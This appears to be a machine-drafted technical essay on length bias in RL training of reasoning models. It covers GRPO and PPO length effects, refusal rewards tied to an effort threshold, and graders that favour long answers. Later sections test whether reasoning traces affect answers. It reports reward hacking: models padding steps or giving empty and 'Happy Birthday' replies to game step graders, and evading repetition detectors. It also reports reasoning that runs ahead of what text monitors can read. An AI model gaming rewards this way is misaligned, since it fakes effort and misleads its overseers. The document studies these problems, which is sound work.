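The weights add up to 1 in both cases, but the difference matters where two responses diverge. Suppose two wrong answers start with the same 500 tokens. One then stops, while the other writes "wait" and fails 4,500 tokens later. Training discourages stopping about ten times as strongly as continuing, so the model becomes more likely to continue. When the advantage is positive, the bias favors short responses, which get more reinforcement per token than long ones.

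In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter.

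They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. A designer therefore has to check the code as well as the name of the algorithm.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small refusal reward has a small effect. In the earlier group of 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage was 3.87 whatever the value of r. If wrong answers earn 0, Dr. GRPO makes it 0.047 when r is 0.05 and 0.75 when r is 0.8. But removing the division also makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

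Other algorithms need different corrections. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives tokens in long and short responses the same weight. Responses can still be long. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way without a length penalty, and its responses averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, with 19.5% accuracy. The best run with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and reached 24.7%.

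GSPO, which adjusts the update for each response as a whole, can instead make responses shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings, and responses grew with GRPO but shrank with GSPO. They explain that GSPO discards more updates from wrong answers than from correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. They corrected for this by multiplying each response's contribution by its length, which made responses longer and improved accuracy. *ReSPO* (2026) describes another length bias in GSPO, in the factor that corrects for samples from an earlier version of the model.

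Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias minor in GRPO, because updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. But average length can stay level while correct answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer, so designers should track the two lengths separately. Length doesn't always grow, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell for two models.

### What this bias does to paid refusals

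None of these experiments used an effort threshold, so the effect on one is an inference. The table gives GRPO's weight per token at two possible lengths, using the earlier group of eight responses, where a wrong answer had an advantage of −1.58 and a refusal past the 2,000-token threshold had +0.42.

| Response | 2,100 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −0.00075 | −0.00026 |
| Refusal past the threshold | +0.00020 | +0.00007 |

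Wrong answers would tend to get longer, while refusals that receive r would tend to get shorter until they were just over 2,000 tokens, since shorter refusals would receive only r₀. If every refusal received r, nothing would stop refusals from getting even shorter, so GRPO's length bias could itself encourage premature refusal.

A cluster of refusals just above k therefore doesn't prove padding, because training would also push a model that once did 6,000 tokens of real work before refusing towards 2,000 tokens. Dr. GRPO would remove this pressure, but not the incentive to pad.

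The direction of the pressure on length also depends on the other responses in the group. When correct answers give a refusal rewarded for effort a negative advantage, GRPO discourages a long refusal less per token than a short one.

### Why unsolved problems can lengthen traces

PPO can also favour longer failures. It uses a second model to predict the final reward at each point in a response, and compares those predictions with what happens. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues analysed how this comparison affects length when the reward arrives only at the end (*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

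PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens, usually shrinking it by 5% at each step. The last token gets all of it, the token before gets 95%, and a token 100 places earlier gets about 0.6%. In a long response, these shares add up to about 20 times the reward, however long the response is. The usual code then averages over all T tokens. If the second model's predictions barely change from token to token, the average loss, which training tries to reduce, is proportional to:

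−20 × R / T

R is the final reward minus the second model's last prediction. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so the longer failure has the lower loss. If R is +1, the loss is −0.02 for the shorter response and −0.002 for the longer one, so the shorter success has the lower loss.

The result depends on averaging over T, because the total would otherwise be about the same at any length. This connects it to the division that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in PPO code. Fatemi and colleagues dispute that group's explanation of GRPO's bias, because a longer response also has more terms to add up before the division. They argue that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the response less likely, so the model keeps writing, though under both explanations failed responses should get longer.

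To test the PPO result, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every attempt received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer. This was a single small run, but it shows that responses can lengthen even when length isn't rewarded and no attempt succeeds.

With GRPO, by contrast, responses on four such problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every reward was equal, so all the advantages were zero, and the only remaining pressure was to stay close to a reference copy of the model.

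A refusal reward can introduce the length bias on problems where every response would otherwise have had zero advantage. If one of 16 responses is a rewarded refusal and the other 15 are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. GRPO spreads that penalty over the length of the response, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token.

Fatemi and colleagues expect the pressure towards longer responses to persist as long as some problems keep producing negative rewards. To counter it, they add a second stage of training on problems that the model solves at least occasionally. After PPO training on eight such problems, the small model's average length over four test sets fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4% because of a large gain on science questions, but accuracy on the three maths sets fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

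A designer who wants to teach a model to refuse can't just remove the unsolved problems, because refusals are most justified on them. But a high proportion of unsolved problems is a reason to expect longer wrong answers, with or without an effort threshold.

### Length penalties and their side effects

Developers often respond to growing traces by penalising length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that subtracting a length penalty from the reward lets a model earn more reward by being brief, even when it fails. In their experiments, the penalty shortened responses quickly but reduced performance at every strength they tried.

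They multiplied the reward by a length factor instead:

reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

α sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 still earns 0, however short it is. On AIME 2024, this method averaged 8,760 tokens and scored 44.0%, compared with 12,885 tokens and 41.0% for standard GRPO.

This method would apply to refusals that receive a positive reward, but it needs care with negative rewards. If α = 0.5 and a group averages 4,000 tokens, a refusal with a reward of 0.3 would get 0.24 at 2,000 tokens and 0.15 at 8,000, which discourages padding. A wrong answer with a reward of −1 would get −0.8 at 2,000 tokens and −0.5 at 8,000, so a longer wrong answer would get a smaller penalty. Li and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, where this problem doesn't arise.

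Short-RL, from Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, restricts a length penalty in three ways:

- It applies only to correct answers.
- It ignores any answer within a set margin of the shortest correct one.
- It switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below its best level so far.

In their logic experiment, the margin was 200 tokens. If the correct answers to a problem were 600, 750, 900 and 1,600 tokens long, the length term would add 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5 to their rewards. With Short-RL, the average response length during training fell from 1,477 tokens to 889, and accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 79% to 93%. When Yuan and colleagues applied an ordinary length penalty from the start, responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell.

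Penalising a whole response also penalises its useful text. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling*, point out that a long correct response can get a negative advantage, which discourages words such as "wait" even where they led to a useful check. A short response can get a positive advantage, which reinforces its redundant text.

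The DECS method uses a small judge model to find where a response first reaches the correct answer, then lowers the reward only for the reasoning after that point. This cut reasoning tokens by more than half across seven benchmarks while maintaining or improving accuracy.

Length penalties can change behaviour outside the training tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths with a penalty on long correct answers, then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked only paragraph by paragraph. When asked to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so the penalty may not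 explain the whole drop.

The researchers also asked a more heavily penalised version of the model to reorganise some code. On two tasks, it often made the important change but left out later code that it should have copied unchanged. When they reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered. The model's reasoning gave no sign that it had decided to leave anything out. A model with this habit might also skip checks before refusing, although the experiment didn't test that.

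### Why most length penalties miss refusals

Short-RL, DECS and many similar methods penalize length only in correct answers, so a model can't earn a bonus for a short wrong answer and remains free to explore problems it hasn't solved. But a refusal on a solvable problem doesn't count as correct, so these penalties don't discourage padding in such a refusal.

DECS is hard to extend to these refusals because they contain no correct answer to mark where useful work ended. When a question is missing a premise, the first mention of the gap can serve as the marker, as it does in the SURE reward, but there is no such marker when a problem is too hard for the model.

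Penalising only correct answers can also make refusing more attractive. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) gave correct answers the full reward of 1 up to 8,000 tokens, then reduced it steadily to 0 at 12,000. Wrong answers earned 0 at any length. If a designer added a refusal reward of 0.3 to this scheme, a correct answer of 10,800 tokens would earn the same as a refusal. On problems that need a long solution, the penalty would work against the persistence that an effort threshold is meant to encourage.

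Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found a related problem with simple length penalties in GRPO. Wrong answers carry no length penalty but still count towards the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct and they average 4,000 tokens, the calculation in effect compares each one with a length of 1,000 tokens. Correct answers to hard problems therefore look far too long. Their method compares correct answers only with each other and weakens the penalty when few responses are correct. Under a simple length penalty, rewarded refusals would add to the problem because they would also enter the average without a length penalty.

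Some length penalties apply to every response. One that Nohara and colleagues tested, called ALP, penalizes each token in proportion to the share of responses to the problem that are correct. ALP treats that share as at least one response, so in a group of 16, the penalty per token when no response is correct is a sixteenth of the penalty when all are. ALP would therefore discourage padded refusals, but most weakly on the problems where the incentive to pad is strongest.

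### A control run

To isolate the effect of the threshold, a designer needs a second training run that differs only in whether a refusal's reward depends on its length. Paying every refusal r would also make refusals more rewarding on average, which could change how often the model refuses. A fairer control pays the same share of refusals but chooses them at random:

1. Train with the threshold, for example k = 2,000, and record at each step what share of refusals reach it.
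2. Train again from the same starting model. At each step, pay r to that share of refusals, chosen at random whatever their length, and r₀ to the rest.
3. Train a third time with a higher threshold, such as k = 4,000.

The runs should use the same problems, algorithm, length limit, penalties and number of steps, and the designer should repeat each run with several random seeds. The designer then tests saved versions of each model on the same unseen problems and records the lengths of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a combined average could rise simply from the model refusing less often and giving more long wrong answers.

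Invented results might look like this:

| Model | Median wrong answer, tokens | Median refusal, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,000 | 900 |
| Control, random payment | 4,800 | 700 |
| Threshold of 2,000 | 4,900 | 2,150 |
| Threshold of 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,200 |

Here, wrong answers lengthened almost as much in the control as in the other runs, so the threshold explains little of that increase. Refusals stayed short in the control, but their length varied with k in the other two runs, which is strong evidence that the threshold lengthened them. The designer would then need to check whether the added text was useful work or padding.

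The comparison should also include accuracy, but *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model may score better simply by listing more candidate answers in a longer response. If accuracy rises only in the threshold runs, the designer should check for this before attributing the gain to more persistent reasoning.

The control run may also collapse into quick refusals, as models did under the flat rewards described earlier. That would leave few wrong answers to compare, so the designer would have to use versions of the model saved before the collapse. If wrong answers get longer in every run, the designer could repeat the control with Dr. GRPO to measure how much of that growth comes from how GRPO normalises its updates.

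## Testing graders for a preference for long answers

A designer who distrusts token counts could ask a person or another model to judge whether an attempt was serious. This helps only if the grader can tell work from filler. Many graders have a verbosity bias, meaning they score longer text higher even when its content is no better. With such a grader, padding a refusal can raise its reward, just as it does under a token threshold.

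### How graders come to favour length

Many graders are reward models. To train one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response people preferred, and adjust the model until it scores the preferred one higher. They then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length at each stage, using three sets of preference data.

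| Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens, before → after training | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Automatically generated pairs | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

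People preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model trained on their ratings scored answers largely by length. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the length of the answers. The reward models learned little from most pairs of answers, and when one was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the positive correlation in the first two sets, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 in the third. The reward models also became 7 to 9 points less accurate.

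Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response was to a target length. On the three datasets, the resulting models beat the original model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the learned rewards. Other language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the results, because on the first dataset, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

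### Correcting for length

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other not to, and developers discard the length-correlated output before reinforcement learning. In the test data, people had preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs.

| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer response | Correct when people preferred the shorter response | Correct overall |
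|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

ODIN's scores had almost no correlation with length, but these figures imply that it still picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a grader is neutral about length when it compares two answers to the same prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) warns that corrections fitted to a correlation across many prompts may not work for choices within one prompt, which is the kind of comparison GRPO makes.

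*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for length in a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. Before the adjustment, the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper fits a regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then recalculates the win rate with the difference in length set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

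This correction created a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's responses and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving only some of the best intact. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7%, but the correction treated its losses as an effect of short length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Restricting the length term lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that one model's corrected win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

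### Current reward models and judges

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school maths problems, using a correct answer of about 171 words, a padded version of about 477 words and a wrong answer of about 184 words. A neutral grader would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model preferred it more often when it was padded, but several newer ones preferred it less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. A grader like this might mark down a long refusal that describes real work.

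The same researchers found that all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A refusal expresses even more doubt, so these graders might score it below a confident wrong answer, however much work came before it.

Language models can also act as judges without special training. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of answers that people had already compared. For every judge, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. With 2,391 comparisons, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.02, so none of these results is distinguishable from zero.

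This is encouraging, but the test used one set of grading instructions and answers whose length varied naturally, so it doesn't show what happens when someone pads an answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested expanded and truncated answers and found that most judges favoured longer text. Three of the five did so whatever the added text contained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to mark down filler while still rewarding complete answers. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers overall, although its correlation in the other study was only 0.0035. Published results for a judge are therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of text it will grade.

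### Graders that score each step

An outcome reward model scores a whole response, while a process reward model, called a step grader here, scores each step of the reasoning. A step grader is the closest existing tool to a judge of effort. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers may train it to predict whether a step is correct or whether it is likely to lead to a correct final answer. Neither target measures whether the step was needed. For example, a step that only restates the problem is correct and leaves the chance of success about the same.

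Step graders can also favour wordy steps. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating them or having a model reword them, without changing the logic. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

To correct this, Zheng and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how much of a score came from wordiness. They gave it a blurred version of each step so it would learn more from surface features than from the reasoning. The final score is the original score minus this estimate and a small penalty per token. They then had each grader choose the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each problem from two maths tests.

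| Grader | Accuracy of the chosen solutions | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| Full correction | 61.5% | 258 |

The penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions but barely improved their accuracy. The full correction made them both shorter and more accurate. In a separate experiment, where the grader supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the full correction also improved accuracy and shortened responses.

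### Why adding up step scores pays for padding

A model can also get more reward by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. Accuracy on competition maths was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data and later fell further.

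The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing. In one response, the early steps were phrases such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. Later steps were single words or an emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which still added to the total. The response earned 146 points. No step can score above 1, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

The invented example below shows how padding affects the result under different ways of combining step scores. The first response is an honest attempt that restates the problem, sets up equations, tries a method, makes an algebra mistake and then refuses. The clipped total subtracts 0.8 from each score and counts any positive result as zero.

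| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Clipped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step attempt | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Same attempt plus five restatements | As above, then 0.9 five times | 7.8 | 0.78 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Five restatements only | 0.9 five times | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Immediate refusal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each restatement adds 0.9 to the sum, so padding more than doubles it. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because easy steps raise the average even though the bad step remains. The minimum stays at 0.3 however many restatements the model adds, since a new step can't raise it.

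*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used the minimum step score in training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the five-step attempt, the first four steps would each get 0.3 and the fifth would get 0. With the sum, each step's return is its own score plus all later scores, so the first step would get 3.3, or 7.8 with the padding.

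They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five maths tests before training. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and the average was around 30% by step 80. The model had learned to write general thoughts about a problem without solving it, because the grader scored those thoughts higher than flawed attempts at a solution. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3%.

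But the last two rows of the table show that, under the minimum, a response can score well by leaving out anything that might be wrong. By step 270, the model trained with the minimum had started to exploit this with replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with empty replies. The grader scored each step without knowing what would follow, so it did not penalise the missing solution. Adding a reward for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems made training more stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

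For refusals, the minimum therefore removes the reward for padding without adding one for effort. It even penalises serious attempts at unsolved problems, because they usually contain a mistake or a dead end. Rewarding correct answers would help less here, since the model gives few or none on the hardest problems.

Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies. One was the clipped total, and the other rewards each step by the difference between its score and the next step's, so the total always equals the first step's score. Using both raised accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. These methods also keep padding from increasing the reward, but neither rewards a thorough refusal more than a quick one.

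### A padding test to run before training

Gao and colleagues checked their rewards on fixed solutions by adding nonsense steps, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence. A length penalty and an average over steps could both still favour the repetitive versions. A designer can run a similar test on refusals before any training:

1. Collect a few hundred refusals from the model, ranging from quick to thorough.
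2. Make padded versions by repeating steps, rewording them at greater length or adding empty ones such as "Let me think about this again".
3. Make shortened versions by deleting only repeated text, and reordered versions by swapping two approaches that don't depend on each other.
4. Make versions with different content by removing a real approach or adding one from another attempt.
5. Ask people to check a sample, to confirm that the versions from steps 2 and 3 contain the same methods, calculations and conclusion as the originals.
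6. Score every version with the settings planned for training, and compare it with its original.

The formatting should stay the same too, because reward models can favour paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes.

Scores should barely change when padding leaves the content the same, and should change clearly when a real approach is added or removed. The designer should also count how often the padded version scores higher. Because GRPO can magnify small differences, a gain of 0.01 that appears nearly every time could still teach the model to pad. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt, the designer should measure the share of failing attempts that pass after padding.

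A judge that compares two attempts should see each pair in both orders. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. Its verdicts were very consistent when the same comparison was repeated in the same order, so repetition would not have revealed the bias.

### When length is evidence of work

Longer answers sometimes deserve higher scores. For example, a refusal that describes three failed approaches has to be longer than one that describes a single approach. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis which concluded that longer responses win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. The researchers who did that analysis also built a benchmark that compares responses of similar length.

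To separate length from content, a designer can vary both. Padding a short refusal gives a long one with the same single approach, while condensing a thorough refusal gives a short one with all three. Invented scores might look like this:

| Real approaches | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The long refusal with three approaches scores 0.25 higher than the short one with one approach. Padding alone adds 0.15, so a model could get 60% of that difference without trying anything new. Comparing only these two refusals would make the whole difference look like a reward for effort. A good grader would give similar scores across each row and clearly higher scores in the second row.

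If a grader fails this test, a general correction for length may cause other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two such corrections, balancing the data by length and using a two-output reward model, each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Changing the grading instructions may be safer. The same paper cites a study of grading rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain. Longer responses met more of these criteria but had no such advantage on criteria about things to avoid. A rubric for effort could therefore credit each distinct method and deduct points for repeating a failed one.

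Even if a grader passes the test once, the designer should repeat the test during training with the model's latest refusals, because the model may find kinds of padding that the designer did not include. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, training collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive responses as correct. Giving no reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

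## Testing whether the reasoning affects the outcome

A grader sees only the text, and filler can look like real reasoning. To test whether the reasoning affected the outcome, researchers cut a reasoning trace short, let the model finish it differently, change one of its steps, or read the model's internal state partway through. Several of these experiments test for performative reasoning, which is text that seems to work out an outcome the model has already settled internally. Most of the experiments studied answers rather than refusals, so a designer has to adapt them to refusals.

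### Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer

The simplest test stops the model partway through its reasoning and makes it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a procedure in which the experimenter keeps the first few steps of a trace, then adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. Repeating this after every step gives a sequence of answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer at one stopping point from whether it also does so at every later one, a stricter criterion that excludes lucky early guesses.

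In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) took reasoning traces from three models on maths, logic and science questions and cut them after every sentence. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. They left out traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so much of the text came after the answer had stabilised even on problems where reasoning helped.

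However, a forced answer isn't always one that the model has settled on. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, stopped the same traces at the same points and used two different wordings to ask for the answer. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% in the final third. One model gave the wrong answer 37 at ten stops in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only about a quarter of 134 cases where the forced answers agreed on it.

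A forced stop may also fail to stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination*, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker partway through traces from four models. Two of them, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, kept reasoning in the answer and later wrote a second marker in 16% to 34% of their responses on average, depending on how the experimenters chose the stopping point. For the 14-billion-parameter model on competition maths, the rate reached about 40% when the cut removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

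If a model keeps reasoning when it is forced to answer from a partial trace, its answer will seem to have settled earlier than it did, because some of the work happened after the cutoff. Experimenters can reduce this error by limiting the length of forced answers and discarding any that resume the reasoning, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* does.

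### Letting the model continue from a partial trace

Prefix resampling keeps the first part of a trace (the prefix) and lets the model continue freely several times. If nearly all the continuations end the same way, the outcome was already predictable at that point.

In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared free continuations with forced answers. After the first 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on competition maths, free continuations recovered the correct answer 92.4% of the time and forced answers only 22.0%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight of Qwen3-32B's free continuations reached the correct answer, −50, while the forced answer was 50.

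Across their experiments, 52% to 88% of tokens came after the answer was recoverable in this way. Those tokens may still be necessary, because the model could do the remaining reasoning in each continuation. A model that reliably solves a problem would pass the test before writing any reasoning. Prefix resampling therefore shows when an outcome becomes predictable, which may be long before the model has done the reasoning.

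Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied prefix resampling to refusals of harmful requests. They chose requests that a model refused after some traces and fulfilled after others, and sampled ten continuations after each sentence of a trace. The first sentence often fixed the outcome in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

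In the smaller model, one opening sentence could lead to consistent refusal while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost complete compliance. An early decision can therefore depend on phrasing rather than judgement. If refusals of hard problems work the same way, a model might give up because of how its trace happened to begin.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a trace is cut once and the model regenerates the rest, its original answer is more likely to reappear if it was correct. Repeated refusals are harder to interpret, because a model that refuses everything would also repeat its refusals.

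### Changing single steps

A third approach changes one step and measures how much the outcome depends on it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly alter the numbers in a step, then force an answer straight after it. They record how much the alteration changes the probability of the model's original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too:

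True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a step rechecks a sum. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.93. With the earlier steps altered, altering the check lowers it from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. The first comparison alone would make the check look useless, but the second shows that the model can use it to recover from an error.

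Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On competition maths, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. To check the scores, they removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for the answer again. Removing the lowest-scoring half mostly preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

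The method needs changes before it can work on refusals. A step such as "this substitution leads back to the original equation" contains no numbers to alter, so the experimenter would have to delete it or replace it with a different claim.

Leaving the conclusion in the trace can also spoil the test. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished trace tend to follow its stated answer, even when the steps no longer support it. The steps did matter while the models were writing them, since fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after the first step. If a trace ends with "I can't solve this", a model reading it will probably refuse however the earlier steps are changed, so the experimenter should remove that statement before testing the steps.

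Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers before or after the commitment boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's traces. They cut the trace at the boundary when altering the earlier text and kept the whole trace when altering the later text.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after altering the earlier text | Same answer after altering the later text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

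They conclude that the later text has little to no influence on the answer. But the comparison was uneven, because the altered later text still followed a complete and correct copy of the earlier reasoning. Even with that copy available, altering half the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using the later text.

### Reading the answer from internal activations

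Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from them, such as the answer the model will eventually give. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace:

- A probe used the activations so far. It gave more weight to informative tokens, because a simpler probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance.
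- A forced answer came from the model itself, which had to choose one of the four options immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and predicted which option the model would choose. It could also reply that the text did not yet show a preference.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need several steps. They trained the probes only on MMLU questions, then applied them to held-out MMLU questions and to GPQA-Diamond.

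On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The next table shows the average difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace. A value near zero means that they rose at about the same rate, so the text tracked the model's internal state.

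| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Reasoning was therefore more performative on easy questions than on hard ones, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Model size also mattered, since on MMLU probes could predict the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its output.

If the answer is already settled, stopping the reasoning at that point should reduce accuracy only a little. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The paper's abstract gives token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.

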